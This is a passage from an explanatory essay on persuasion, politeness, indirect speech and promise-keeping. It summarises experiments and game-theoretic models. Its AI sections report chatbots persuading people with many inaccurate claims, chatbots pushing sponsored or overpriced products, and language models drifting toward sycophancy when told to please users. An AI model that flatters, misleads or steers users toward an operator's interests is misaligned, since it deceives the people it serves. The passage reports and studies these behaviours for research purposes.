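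Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. The most effective strategy was to supply many facts and pieces of evidence, but this reduced accuracy. When told to use information, the newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The inaccuracy doesn't seem to explain the strategy's success, since a Llama model told to make up information made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

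Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with human persuaders, including experts. The models moved opinions by 13 to 14 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary online workers, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite debaters. The debaters reached 9.7 after coaching that let them study the AI's methods. The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length. These limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

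Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4. One conversation is therefore unlikely to determine how someone votes a year later, though the effects of repeated conversations might add up.

The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. But people who can't check a speaker's claims can still ask why the speaker is making them, if they know that the speaker has an aim.

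### Telling people what the AI wants

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested whether a short warning would prompt this question. Some of their 3,208 American participants read the warning before talking to a chatbot that tried to change their minds about housing policy or another political topic. They read that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that someone can prompt a model to persuade, and that the model may then present information selectively.

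The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%), an average of about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people as well which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable further difference, perhaps because that becomes obvious within a message or two.

The 48% is uncertain because the chatbot usually argued against the participant's first answer, and people who give a high or low answer tend to give a more moderate one when asked again, even when no one has persuaded them. Some of the change in the unwarned group may therefore not have been persuasion. If so, the warning removed more than half of the real effect. The comparison between warned and unwarned participants is still sound because the researchers assigned them at random.

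A warning that leaves out the motive seems to achieve nothing. On 2 August 2026 a rule in the European Union's AI Act took effect that requires providers of chatbots to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. In the week before, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. They chose 60 issues on which earlier chatbots had been especially persuasive:

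| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's side |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

This pattern fits the vigilance model. At least 98% of participants in every group already knew they were talking to an AI, and the label contains no information about the speaker's reward or λ. The third version disclosed the side the chatbot would take, its method and its instruction to hide its goal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which of these mattered most, but an instruction to conceal a goal is strong evidence of a low λ.

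However, knowing a speaker's motive doesn't always weaken the speaker's influence. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which about 2,000 people chose an e-book from a catalogue with a random fifth of its titles designated as sponsored. Of those using an ordinary search page that placed sponsored titles near the top, 22% chose one, compared with 61% of those using a chatbot that tried to sell the sponsored titles. When chatbot users were warned in advance and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, 56% still chose one, and the reduction was not statistically significant.

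The shoppers may have had less reason to resist than the voters. Sponsored books were no worse than the others on average, because the researchers had picked them at random, and a good description of a book gives a reader good reason to want it. Participants kept their book instead of taking a dollar about equally often whether or not the chatbot had pushed it. Among those who had used a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points after they learned which books were sponsored.

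A sponsored product can also be clearly worse for the buyer. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a test in which most of 23 leading models, when gently nudged by the operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Adding the best of four short user prompts reduced sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models.

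Disclosing a motive may be less effective against flattery. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that detailed warnings about a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users changed what people thought of the chatbot, but didn't make them less likely to accept its advice. One explanation it offers is that such a chatbot influences people by making them feel understood, and a warning doesn't change that feeling.

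### When suspicion rejects good advice

A warning can protect people from a manipulative chatbot and still leave them worse informed, if it makes them discount accurate claims as heavily as false ones. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI, but they didn't test the warning on a chatbot trying to correct a false belief. The listeners in the 2026 persuasion study could hardly tell true claims from false ones, so there is little reason to expect a warning to make them discount only the false ones.

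Honest speakers can suffer too. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, participants who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported heavier penalties for the campaign. A health authority that openly uses a chatbot to encourage vaccination might meet the same reaction, even though its aims largely match its listeners' interests.

*Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?* reports that participants in experiments often give other people's answers too little weight, even when using those answers would improve their own. It also reports that competition encouraged dishonest advice and reduced the influence of what participants learned from each other. Some of this caution is reasonable, since competitors do mislead, but habitual caution can also lead people to ignore useful advice from someone who has no reason to lie.

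Listeners lose the most from discounting advice when they are sure that λ is 0. In the first table of this section, a recommendation raises the belief of a customer who fully trusts the speaker from 50% to 95%, but leaves the belief of one who considers the speaker purely selfish at 50%. Repeating the advice would not help the second customer, because a selfish speaker would repeat it whatever the truth. Oktar and colleagues suggest that this helps political disagreements persist. Supporters of each party may hear the same testimony, but each side assumes that the other's speakers are serving themselves. More evidence from those speakers would then change little until listeners revised their view of the speakers' motives, which may be why conversations where people exchange personal stories sometimes succeed.

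## Feedback on a bad poem: politeness as a trade-off between goals

A poet has reason to doubt a friend's praise even when the friend earns no money by giving it, because friends like to be kind. Linguists often explain this kindness with the idea of face, which is central to Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's 1987 theory of politeness. Face is the approval and autonomy that a person can claim in dealings with others. Criticising a poem threatens the poet's claim to approval, and asking for a favour threatens the listener's claim to autonomy.

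Speakers can soften such threats with positive politeness, which offers sympathy, for example through compliments, or with negative politeness, which shows deference, for example through apologies and hedges (summarised in Lee and Pinker, 2010, *Rationales for Indirect Speech*). They can also hint. The theory predicts more softening when the listener is more powerful, the two are less close or the request is a greater imposition.

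This explains why people soften bad news but not which words they will choose. A friend could call a bad poem "terrible", lie and call it "good", or say that it "wasn't terrible". Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020) modelled this choice mathematically in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, using the Rational Speech Acts framework.

### Three goals and their utilities

The speaker in this model gives a weight to each of three goals and subtracts a small cost for longer messages:

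U(message) = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × self-presentation − cost

Suppose hearts measure the quality of a poem. The three goals are then:

information = ln P(true number of hearts | message)

kindness = Σ P(number of hearts | message) × number of hearts

self-presentation = ln P(φ | message)

The first is the usual RSA utility. The second is the rating the poet will expect after hearing the message, whatever the poem deserves. The third depends on what the poet concludes about the speaker. The number φ is how the speaker wants to appear to balance information and kindness, from 0 (only kind) to 1 (only informative). A speaker who wants to seem both honest and kind chooses a φ in between.

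All three probabilities are assigned by a pragmatic listener, who knows that people tell white lies and infers both the poem's quality and the speaker's motives. This listener imagines a simpler speaker, who has only the first two goals and talks to a literal listener.

### "Terrible", "not terrible" or "good"?

*Politeness*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives measurements of how well each phrase fits a poem that deserves a given number of hearts out of five. For a one-heart poem, "terrible" fits with probability 0.96, "not terrible" 0.04 and "good" 0.01. For a two-heart poem, the probabilities are 0.52, 0.44 and 0.04.

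Before hearing anything, the poet considers all five ratings equally likely. The poet also thinks the speaker is equally likely to be purely informative, purely kind, or mixed, with a third of the weight on information and two thirds on kindness (φ = 1/3). If each kind of speaker chooses among the three phrases with precision 3, and "not" costs nothing extra, the poet draws these conclusions:

| Message | Belief that the poem deserves one heart | Average expected rating | Belief that the speaker is mixed |
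|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | 58% | 1.4 | 15% |
| "Not terrible" | 16% | 3.0 | 46% |
| "Good" | 12% | 3.4 | 31% |

"Not terrible" is best only in the last column. A speaker who cared only about being informative would call a one-heart poem "terrible", and one who cared only about being kind would usually call it "good", so "not terrible" suggests a speaker who cares about both.

With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, for example, the utility of "not terrible" is 0.4 × ln 0.155 + 0.4 × 3.02 + 0.2 × ln 0.46, or 0.31. The highest utility in each row of this table is in bold:

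| Weights on information, kindness and self-presentation | "Terrible" | "Not terrible" | "Good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4, 0 | **0.24** | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.44 | 0.58 | **0.66** |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | −0.03 | **0.31** | 0.29 |
| 0.36, 0.11, 0.54 | −1.07 | **−0.76** | −1.02 |

"Not terrible" is never the best choice when only the first two goals have weight. It beats "good" only if the weight on information is above 0.62, and it beats "terrible" only if that weight is below 0.55. If the first two goals have equal weight, "not terrible" becomes the best choice once self-presentation has a weight of at least 0.17. The last row uses the weights that Yoon and colleagues estimated for people who were trying to be both informative and kind.

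This result assumes that the poet suspects white lies. If the poet took the feedback literally, "not terrible" would be the best choice even without the third goal, as long as the weight on information was between 0.18 and 0.36. A penalty of 0.25 for the extra word would remove this exception.

### What people chose to say

Yoon and colleagues recruited 202 people in the United States through an online marketplace. Each read 12 scenarios, such as one in which Bob recites a poem and asks Ann how good it was. The scenarios combined four ratings, from zero to three hearts, with three goals for Ann: to be informative, to make Bob feel good, or both. Without being told anything about self-presentation, participants chose what Ann would say by combining "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing".

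As the researchers had predicted in a registered plan, participants used more negation for bad work when Ann wanted to be both informative and kind than when she had only one of these goals. The table compares the full model with versions that leave out one or two of the goals. A log Bayes factor below zero means that the data favour the full model, after allowing for its greater flexibility:

| Goals in the model | Variance explained | Log Bayes factor against the full model |
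|---|---|---|
| Information, kindness, self-presentation | 97% | – |
| Information, self-presentation | 96% | −11 |
| Information, kindness | 92% | −25 |
| Information | 83% | −275 |
| Kindness, self-presentation | 23% | −864 |
| Self-presentation | 23% | −874 |
| Kindness | 22% | −886 |

The full model explained the data over 50,000 times better than the next best one. The simpler models also correlate highly with the data, partly because participants almost never chose some phrases. The models differ most for work that deserves no hearts, where only the full model reproduces participants' strong preference for "not terrible" and "not bad".

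Removing kindness worsens the model less than removing self-presentation. Even when Ann's goal was only to make Bob feel good, the estimated weight on self-presentation was 0.44, compared with 0.31 on kindness. But kindness is measured in hearts and the other two goals in logarithms, so the weights don't directly measure importance. Participants also predicted what Ann would say instead of speaking for themselves, so the weights may describe their idea of a polite person.

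People's actions provide some separate evidence for the third goal. In *Taking others for granted*, Btesh, Lagnado and Gerstenberg had 99 people play a game in which delivering an item for another character made the player late for work. Players delivered it about 50% of the time when the character already trusted them highly, but 79% of the time when trust was moderate and 77% when it was low. A player who cared only about the character's welfare would have no reason to help less when trust was high, but one who wanted to appear helpful would have less to gain from a character who was already convinced.

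### A hint to a police officer

Ann and Bob have largely the same interests, but people also speak indirectly to listeners who might harm them. *The logic of indirect speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee, 2008) gives the example of a driver who wants to bribe a police officer without knowing whether the officer is corrupt.

Suppose the fine is 100, a bribe costs 50, and an arrest for bribery costs the driver 1,000. Let k be the probability that the officer is corrupt. A driver who says nothing pays 100. One who openly offers money expects to pay 50k + 1,000(1 − k). The driver can instead ask whether there is some way to "take care of it here". If a corrupt officer takes the hint, and an honest one can't prove it was a bribe and writes the ticket, the expected cost is 50k + 100(1 − k).

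| Chance that the officer is corrupt | Say nothing | Open offer | Hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 905 | 95 |
| 50% | 100 | 525 | 75 |
| 95% | 100 | 97.50 | 52.50 |
| 100% | 100 | 50 | 50 |

An open offer is better than silence only if k is above about 95%. The hint is better than silence whenever there is any chance of corruption, and better than an open offer unless corruption is certain.

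The hint has this advantage because honest and corrupt officers need different amounts of certainty before they act. If they were equally likely to act on a hint, its expected result for the driver would always fall between those of silence and an open offer, so one of those two would be at least as good. In Lee and Pinker's illustration, a corrupt officer takes the money once 80% sure that the driver means a bribe. An honest one makes an arrest only when 99% sure, because innocent drivers sometimes say the same words and a false arrest could have serious consequences. The driver should therefore aim for a remark that makes the officer between 80% and 99% sure.

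A hint has to protect the driver very well when the penalty is this high. If half of officers are corrupt and all the corrupt ones accept, hinting is worse on average than staying silent once honest officers arrest more than one in 18 of the drivers who hint. *Communication and deniability* points out that some denials are much more credible than others, so the wording of the hint matters.

Lee and Pinker call this the theory of the strategic speaker and extend it to cases without legal penalties. A journalist whose magazine had asked him to bribe head waiters for a restaurant table dreaded being told off, so he always hinted at the bribe instead of offering it openly. Lee and Pinker argue that an open bribe treats an authority as a trading partner, and that the embarrassment of this mismatch deters the speaker as the risk of arrest would.

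### Politeness and deniability come apart

Hints seem to be more than an extreme form of politeness that people use when a request seriously threatens the listener's face. Lee and Pinker asked 114 people to choose what a character would say in four situations. When a new employee needed help with a difficult analysis, the most popular choice was an apologetic but clear request, however senior or unfamiliar the helper was and however much time the task needed. Only 21% to 34% of choices were hints. But 91% of people chose a hint for a sexual proposition, 86% for a threat and 58% for a bribe, although ratings of power, distance and imposition were mostly no higher in these situations.

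In a second experiment, 23 Harvard students divided 100 points among four ways of approaching an officer. They preferred more direct wording when fewer officers were honest and when the fine was higher relative to the other costs. They also thought an honest officer was less likely to make an arrest after a hint than a corrupt officer was to accept it, as the theory requires.

However, the students remained somewhat vague even when every officer was corrupt and a hint could not save them any money. Lee and Pinker attribute this to a further kind of deniability. When 31 students judged how certain the officer would be of the driver's meaning, all but one answered 100% for an open offer, while most answered 99% for a thinly veiled one. An open offer also makes the driver's intention common knowledge, so each person knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. After a hint, both can carry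 on as if nothing had happened.

One of their predictions failed. They expected a hint to become less clear when the listener repeated it to a third person, which would protect the speaker from gossip. In the sexual proposition scenario, participants instead thought a woman's friend would be more certain of the man's meaning than the woman herself.

### Other reasons to hint

In *The puzzle of indirect speech*, Terkourafi argues against separating hints from politeness. In *The importance of being indirect* (Terkourafi, 2014), she also questions the common assumptions that indirect speech always has a direct alternative and that speakers always use it strategically.

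Yoon and colleagues argue that explaining most polite speech doesn't require a separate theory of deniability. People are polite to friends, whose interests they share, and may take more care with a friend's feelings than with a stranger's. The researchers accept that deniability probably matters more when interests conflict. The poem and the bribe may therefore be different problems that happen to have similar solutions. Ann wants Bob to recognise her motives, but the driver doesn't want an honest officer to be able to prove that he meant to offer a bribe.

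A hint can also make the speaker feel better about a dishonest act. Chakroff, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *An Indecent Proposal*, asked 155 people about unethical proposals such as bribing a head waiter. Participants considered indirect versions more morally acceptable and easier to get away with. When they estimated how likely they were to make a proposal themselves, their answers depended more on its acceptability (a regression coefficient of 0.62) than on the chance of avoiding blame (0.20). When they estimated how likely other people were to make it, avoiding blame mattered more (0.38, compared with 0.24 for acceptability). Participants were judging imaginary situations, though, and they may prefer to explain their own conduct by morality and other people's by fear of punishment.

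People usually take "not good" to mean something close to "bad", but they don't take "not bad" to mean "good" to the same extent. The newest experiments, in *Speakers Use Indirect Language to Pursue Their Own Goals* (Gotzner and Scontras, 2026), test how listeners interpret such language. Each of the three experiments recruited 60 Americans. The researchers described the speaker's habits to them and asked what the speaker meant.

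The difference between positive and negative words was statistically significant for speakers who habitually denied what they had implied, but not for those who stood by it. It was also significant for speakers protecting their own image, but not for those protecting the listener's feelings. In a third experiment, there was no clear difference for either habitually positive or habitually negative speakers. Gotzner and Scontras conclude that deniability is the main cause. They consider their results compatible with Yoon and colleagues' model, which also includes the speaker's own image.

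The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the pattern of significant results suggests. On the scale of the combined analysis, the estimated effect was 0.45 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.75) for speakers protecting their own image and 0.24 (−0.07 to 0.55) for those protecting the listener. These intervals overlap widely, so the two effects could plausibly be equal. The same is true for deniers and committed speakers, with estimates of 0.31 and 0.07.

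### Politeness weights in language models

People often ask language models for feedback on their work, so it matters how they balance truth and kindness. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, gave models similar scenarios with the same eight phrases and estimated the weights that best explained the models' answers. They tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all since superseded, with no reasoning or a low or medium reasoning budget.

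Without a stated goal, models put more weight on appearing informative when they reasoned. Their φ was 0.23 higher with a low reasoning budget than without reasoning, and 0.21 higher with a medium one. Instructions to be informative, kind or both changed the models' weights in ways that made sense, but the changes were larger than those the same goals produced in people.

The researchers also proposed a way to recognise sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of truth. They expected a sycophantic speaker, who mainly wants to look kind, to have a low φ, a high weight on self-presentation, and low weights on information and kindness. All three families moved towards this pattern when told to make someone feel good rather than inform them, and the change was sharpest between no reasoning and a low reasoning budget. Reasoning did less to strengthen the effects of the other two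 instructions.

This is promising, but it is not yet a test for sycophancy, because the models had been instructed to please. Murthy and colleagues suggest applying the method to models deliberately trained to be sycophantic. The estimates are also rough. On answers set aside for testing, the fitted weights had an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for weights drawn at random.

Murthy and colleagues trained each of two small models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, on two sets of preferred answers with two algorithms. Most of the change in the weights on the different goals happened in the first quarter of training. Training on answers that emphasised instruction-following and truthfulness led to a higher weight on information than training on answers that emphasised helpfulness and harmlessness.

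The starting model mattered more than the answers or the algorithm. Qwen kept a higher weight on information than Llama throughout. Murthy and colleagues suggest that the data used in initial training has a lasting influence, but both models had already been through instruction training, which could also explain the difference. Either way, a developer who wants less flattery may need to start before the final round of training.

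Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, compared models with people. When told to be both informative and kind, Llama 3.3 70B, the best open model they tested, also preferred "wasn't terrible" for work that deserved no hearts. But models sometimes softened bad news even when told only to inform.

They then let 156 people and three models reply in their own words. Only 35 of the 1,248 replies softened an evaluation by negating an adjective, so speakers rarely use the phrase at the centre of Yoon and colleagues' experiment when they have other options. Models often combined a compliment with a suggestion instead. Other people preferred the models' replies to the human ones 66% of the time. The models also hedged good reviews more than people did, which could make a user doubt the praise. The preference ratings would not capture this possible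 drawback, because the evaluators never had to work out what the speaker really thought.

### Is a white lie deception?

Someone who calls a one-heart poem "good" and hopes to be believed is lying, even if the motive is kind. The statement is also deceptive under the comparative definition from the marble game, because "terrible" would have left the poet with a more accurate belief. A poet who suspects white lies is misled less, but in the worked example, hearing "good" still lowers the poet's belief that the poem deserves one heart from 20% to 12%.

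If deception must also serve the speaker's own ends, whether a white lie counts as deception depends on how much weight the speaker gives each goal. A speaker who calls the poem good in order to look kind is deceiving the poet in this sense, but one who cares only about the poet's feelings is not, like the mushroom guide who tells a helpful falsehood. Yoon and colleagues' estimates suggest that people usually have both motives, so many white lies are at least partly self-serving.

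"Not terrible" can be a dishonest compromise too. It is almost always false of a one-heart poem, and it lowers the probability the poet gives to the true rating from 20% to 16%. For a two-heart poem, it is true nearly half the time and raises that probability to 24%. The driver's hint, by contrast, need not create any false belief. Both kinds of officer may understand it, though the honest one can't prove what the driver meant.

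## A promise before a trust game: commitments as terms in the utility function

People make promises to tie themselves to what they say, whereas a driver who hints at a bribe wants to avoid being tied to it. A promise is about the speaker's own future action, so the speaker can make it true by keeping it. But if nobody can enforce the promise and the two people will never deal with each other again, a speaker who cares only about money has no reason to keep it.

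Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, studied this problem with a game that represents a business project. An employer decides whether to hire a worker. If the employer doesn't, each gets $5. A hired worker who shirks gets $14, and the employer gets nothing. A hired worker who works hard gets $10, and the employer gets $12 with probability 5/6 and nothing otherwise, or $10 on average. An employer who ends up with nothing can't tell whether the worker shirked or was unlucky.

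A self-interested worker shirks, because shirking pays $14 and working hard pays $10. An employer who expects this doesn't hire, and both get $5 when they could have averaged $10 each. A promise to work hard changes none of these payments. A worker who planned to shirk would promise too, so the employer should ignore the promise.

### What workers wrote and did

The experiment took place at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Participants played once with a stranger and knew their roles only as A and B. In some sessions, workers could write whatever they liked to the employer before the hiring decision. In other sessions employers wrote to workers, and in the rest nobody wrote. Some sessions also raised the payment for not hiring from $5 to $7. Workers chose what they would do if hired before learning the employer's decision.

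| Payment if not hired | Who could write | Employers who hired | Workers who chose hard work | Pairs in which both happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | nobody | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| $5 | worker | 74% | 67% | 50% |
| $5 | employer | 67% | 39% | 26% |
| $7 | nobody | 23% | 25% | 8% |
| $7 | worker | 47% | 49% | 31% |

Messages from workers made both sides more cooperative, while messages from employers had no clear effect. About half of the workers who could write promised to work hard or said they intended to. Of these, 79% chose hard work, compared with 33% of those who wrote something else or nothing. Employers were right to notice the difference, because in the $7 version they earned $8.30 on average when they hired a worker who had promised and only $1.60 when they hired one who hadn't.

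Some of this difference arises because people who already intend to work hard are more willing to promise it. But that can't explain the whole effect, because workers as a group chose hard work more often when they could write.

Concern for the employer's payoff can't explain it either. Suppose a worker puts weight λ on the employer's payoff and 1 − λ on their own. Hard work is then worth 10 to them and shirking 14(1 − λ), so they work hard if λ is above 2/7, whether or not they made a promise. A wish to repay kindness would even give the worker less reason to work hard after a promise. As Charness and Dufwenberg point out, an employer who hires because they believe a promise expects to profit from hiring, and so has done the worker less of a favour.

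### Guilt and the cost of breaking one's word

Charness and Dufwenberg's own explanation is guilt aversion, a dislike of giving people less than they expected. Let τ be the worker's estimate of how likely the employer thinks hard work is. The employer then expects 10τ from hiring, and gets nothing if the worker shirks. If γ measures the worker's sensitivity to guilt, the two choices are worth:

shirking = 14 − γ × 10τ

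hard work = 10

The worker chooses hard work when γ × 10τ is more than 4. Suppose γ is 0.6. If the worker thinks the employer puts the chance of hard work at 50%, guilt lowers the value of shirking by 3, to 11, and the worker shirks. If a promise raises this estimate to 80%, guilt lowers the value of shirking by 4.8, to 9.2, and the worker keeps the promise.

The alternative to guilt is to subtract a fixed amount, c, from the worker's utility for breaking a promise. After a promise, shirking is worth 14 − c, so the worker keeps the promise if c is more than 4, whatever the employer expects. This is a utility function over behaviour in the plainest sense, because the extra term depends only on whether the worker does what they said. In the guilt model, a promise matters only if it changes what the worker thinks the employer expects.

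The two utilities give the same answer when an employer believes the worker's own promise, but they can differ in other situations. Hard work is worth 10 in every row of this table:

| Situation | Employer's expectation of hard work | Value of shirking with guilt (γ = 0.6) | Value of shirking with a cost of breaking one's word (c = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 50% | 11 | 14 |
| Worker's own promise, believed | 80% | 9.2 | 9 |
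| Worker's own promise, doubted | 50% | 11 | 9 |
| Somebody else's promise, believed | 80% | 9.2 | 14 |

The third row shows a weakness of promises that rely on guilt. The worker has less reason to keep a promise that the employer doubts. Trust and distrust can therefore both be self-fulfilling, much as informative talk and babbling can both be equilibria of the same cheap-talk game. But a worker with a high enough c keeps the promise even if the employer doesn't believe it.

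An enforceable contract, like the prosecutor's legal duty to report his test results, relies on neither motive. A fine of more than $4 for shirking would make hard work the better choice even for a selfish worker. But a court would have to establish what the worker did, which is difficult here because bad luck and shirking can leave the employer with the same result.

### Evidence for guilt, and its limits

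After the choices, Charness and Dufwenberg paid employers for accurately guessing how many workers had chosen hard work, and workers for accurately guessing what employers had guessed. In the $5 version with messages from workers, those who chose hard work guessed, on average, that employers put the probability of hard work at 73%. The average guess among those who shirked was 45%. The same pattern appeared in all five versions of the game, as guilt aversion predicts.

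Charness and Dufwenberg also argue that a fixed cost of lying explains too little. It doesn't account for generosity where nobody has made a statement, and it implies that poker players should feel bad about bluffing. When they compared the $5 sessions in which workers wrote messages with those in which employers did, they found that workers with the same guess were no more likely to work hard if they could make promises.

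That comparison involved only 88 workers. The guesses may also have followed from the choices, since someone who has decided to work hard can easily assume that others expected it. And workers' guesses were only slightly higher after a promise, averaging 63% compared with 55% otherwise. At these averages, a worker needs a γ of at least 0.63 to keep a promise and at least 0.73 to work hard without one. Only workers between those two values would choose differently, and that is a narrow range to explain a gap between 33% and 79%. The gap could also arise partly because people who make promises are more inclined to work hard anyway, and partly because workers dislike breaking a promise in itself.

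### Switching the person who received the promise

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, created the situation in the last row of the table, where the other person believes a promise that somebody else made. He had 192 students in Jena chat in pairs without knowing which of them would later make the worker's choice. Most promised to choose the generous option, which gave them €10 and the other person €10 on average, over the selfish one, which gave them €14 and the other person nothing.

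The computer then picked one person in each pair to be the chooser and, half the time, replaced the other with a recipient from a different pair. Choosers knew about the switch and could read the new recipient's earlier chat. Recipients didn't know, so they expected as much from a promise whether or not the person who had made it was still their partner.

The table shows the choices of people who had made a promise during their chat:

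| Recipient | Chooser's estimate of what the recipient expected (0 to 1) | Generous choices |
|---|---|---|
| Person to whom the chooser made the promise | 0.80 | 73% |
| New person, who had received somebody else's promise | 0.76 | 54% |
| New person, who had received no promise | 0.62 | 52% |

Promisers were much less generous after a switch, although they thought that the new recipient expected nearly as much. An aversion to breaking one's own word can explain this, but guilt about disappointed expectations can't. The bottom two rows are just as hard to explain by guilt aversion, because a promise from somebody else raised the chooser's estimate of what the recipient expected without making the chooser clearly more generous. Vanberg concludes that people prefer to keep promises for their own sake. He adds that people who break a promise may well feel guilty about the broken obligation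 rather than the other person's disappointment.

### Replies to the switching experiment

Switching partners removes the personal link between the promiser and the person who relies on the promise. In *Promises and expectations*, Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) kept that link and used a random device to change the employer's expectations. In their experiment with 280 students in Los Angeles, the device decided whether the worker could pay the employer anything. Both players learned whether it was reliable (a 5/6 chance of allowing payment) or unreliable (a 1/6 chance). If the employer is equally confident in the worker in both cases, the payment the employer expects is five times as large with the reliable device.

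Workers who had promised and were able to pay gave $7.08 on average with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one. They had made the same promise in both cases, so the difference must come from the employer's expectations. The difference was small, considering how much those expectations should have changed. Workers also made the two decisions side by side, which may have encouraged them to choose different amounts.

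The device made no significant difference among workers who hadn't made a promise. Ederer and Stremitzer therefore propose conditional guilt aversion, in which people mind disappointing an expectation only if their own promise supports it. This also fits Vanberg's results, because his choosers had promised nothing to the new recipients. The evidence that guilt requires a promise is weaker than the evidence that expectations matter, because workers chose whether to promise, and those who did may simply be more prone to guilt.

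Partner switching has a different effect in the original game, where only workers send messages. When 226 students in Rome played it, workers who had made a promise chose hard work 74% of the time with the employer they had promised, 70% with an employer who had received another worker's promise, and 59% with an employer who had received no promise. Guilt aversion predicts this pattern, which is close to the reverse of Vanberg's result.

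One possible reason is that Vanberg's participants usually exchanged promises before either knew who would have to keep one, so they may have felt bound by an agreement. In an experiment with two-way messages, *Promises or Agreements?* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2022) found that people were most inclined to keep a promise when the other person had made one too. The balance between the two motives may also differ between people. *Guilt aversion and moral commitment* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that men were more averse to guilt and women more influenced by moral commitment.

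Grubiak (2025) mentions another motive, the wish not to be seen as a promise breaker. It probably matters less in Charness and Dufwenberg's game, where an employer can't be sure that a worker shirked. The experimenters could still have found out who shirked, but *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated the experiment with a procedure that hid individual choices from the experimenters too, and the results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

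### Does the promise itself do the work?

*Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* questions the assumption behind all these theories, that making a promise changes what people do. In its trust game, people who wrote promises were more trustworthy even when their messages never reached the other player. However, people cooperated just as often on average when the rules allowed messages but not promises. This suggests that cooperative people like to make promises and would have cooperated anyway.

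The form of the message matters too. In *Broken Promises* (2008), Charness and Dufwenberg replaced free-form messages with a ready-made promise that workers could choose to send. People then behaved much as they did without any messages. Perhaps a promise in the worker's own words shows more thought, or creates a stronger personal connection, than a ready-made one.

Field experiments give stronger evidence that promises affect behaviour. *Promises on the go* describes two experiments with 406 German students at a cafeteria. In one, students received €4 after promising to pay back at least half, and 63% did so, although they faced no foreseeable penalty for keeping it all. In a control group that was free to choose, only 22% returned money. In the other experiment, 54% of students kept a promise to post a stamped card within a week. So did 52% of those who made the same commitment without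 the word "promise", so the word itself seems to have added little.

### When an offer of six dollars means five

If breaking a promise lowers an agent's utility, we need a way to tell what the agent promised, and the literal words may be a poor guide. Casella, Kartik and colleagues show in *Communication in context* that competition can change how people understand a promise. In their game, a sender first fills in the number in the message "If you decide to play with me, I will give you x dollars". The receiver then decides whether to play. If the receiver declines, each gets $2. If the receiver accepts, the sender divides $10 however they like. In the competitive version, two senders make offers and the receiver can play with only one.

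The researchers ran both versions in a New York laboratory and online. Across all the laboratory rounds, competition raised the average offer from $4.90 to $5.90. It didn't significantly raise what senders gave, what receivers expected to get or how often receivers agreed to play.

Competition therefore seems to have inflated the offers without making people more or less trusting. Few single senders offered $6, and more than half of those who did gave nothing. With two senders, the $6 offer was much more common, and fewer than a fifth of those who made it gave nothing. On average, senders who offered $6 under competition gave about as much as single senders who offered $5. In the laboratory, receivers most often expected $5 after either offer. Casella and colleagues summarise this as "6 is the new 5", although online participants took the offers more literally.

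They argue that guilt aversion has trouble explaining the change. A guilt-averse sender cares about what the receiver expects, and if everybody understood "9" to mean 5, offering 9 would cause no more guilt than offering 5. Nothing in the theory ties an expectation to a particular number, whereas a cost of breaking one's word does, because it depends on the difference between what the sender said and gives.

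In the simplest model, some senders always keep their word and the rest always give nothing. An honest sender without a rival has no reason to offer more than $5, because receivers believe that offer often enough. With a rival, an honest sender may offer $6 to improve the chance of being chosen. Dishonest senders then offer $6 too, because they never have to pay it. If five out of six senders who offer $6 keep their word, the offer is worth $5 on average, the same as a $5 offer that is always kept, so receivers are willing to accept either. The model doesn't explain why some laboratory senders offered $7, and real transfers varied more than it allows.

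The inflated offers also make it unclear what the utility function should penalise. If both sides understand that "6" means about 5, it is unclear why a sender who gives 5 should feel that they have broken their word. Casella and colleagues leave this question open. A penalty for lying affects this sender only if it applies to the literal words rather than the shared meaning.

### Language models and assigned promises

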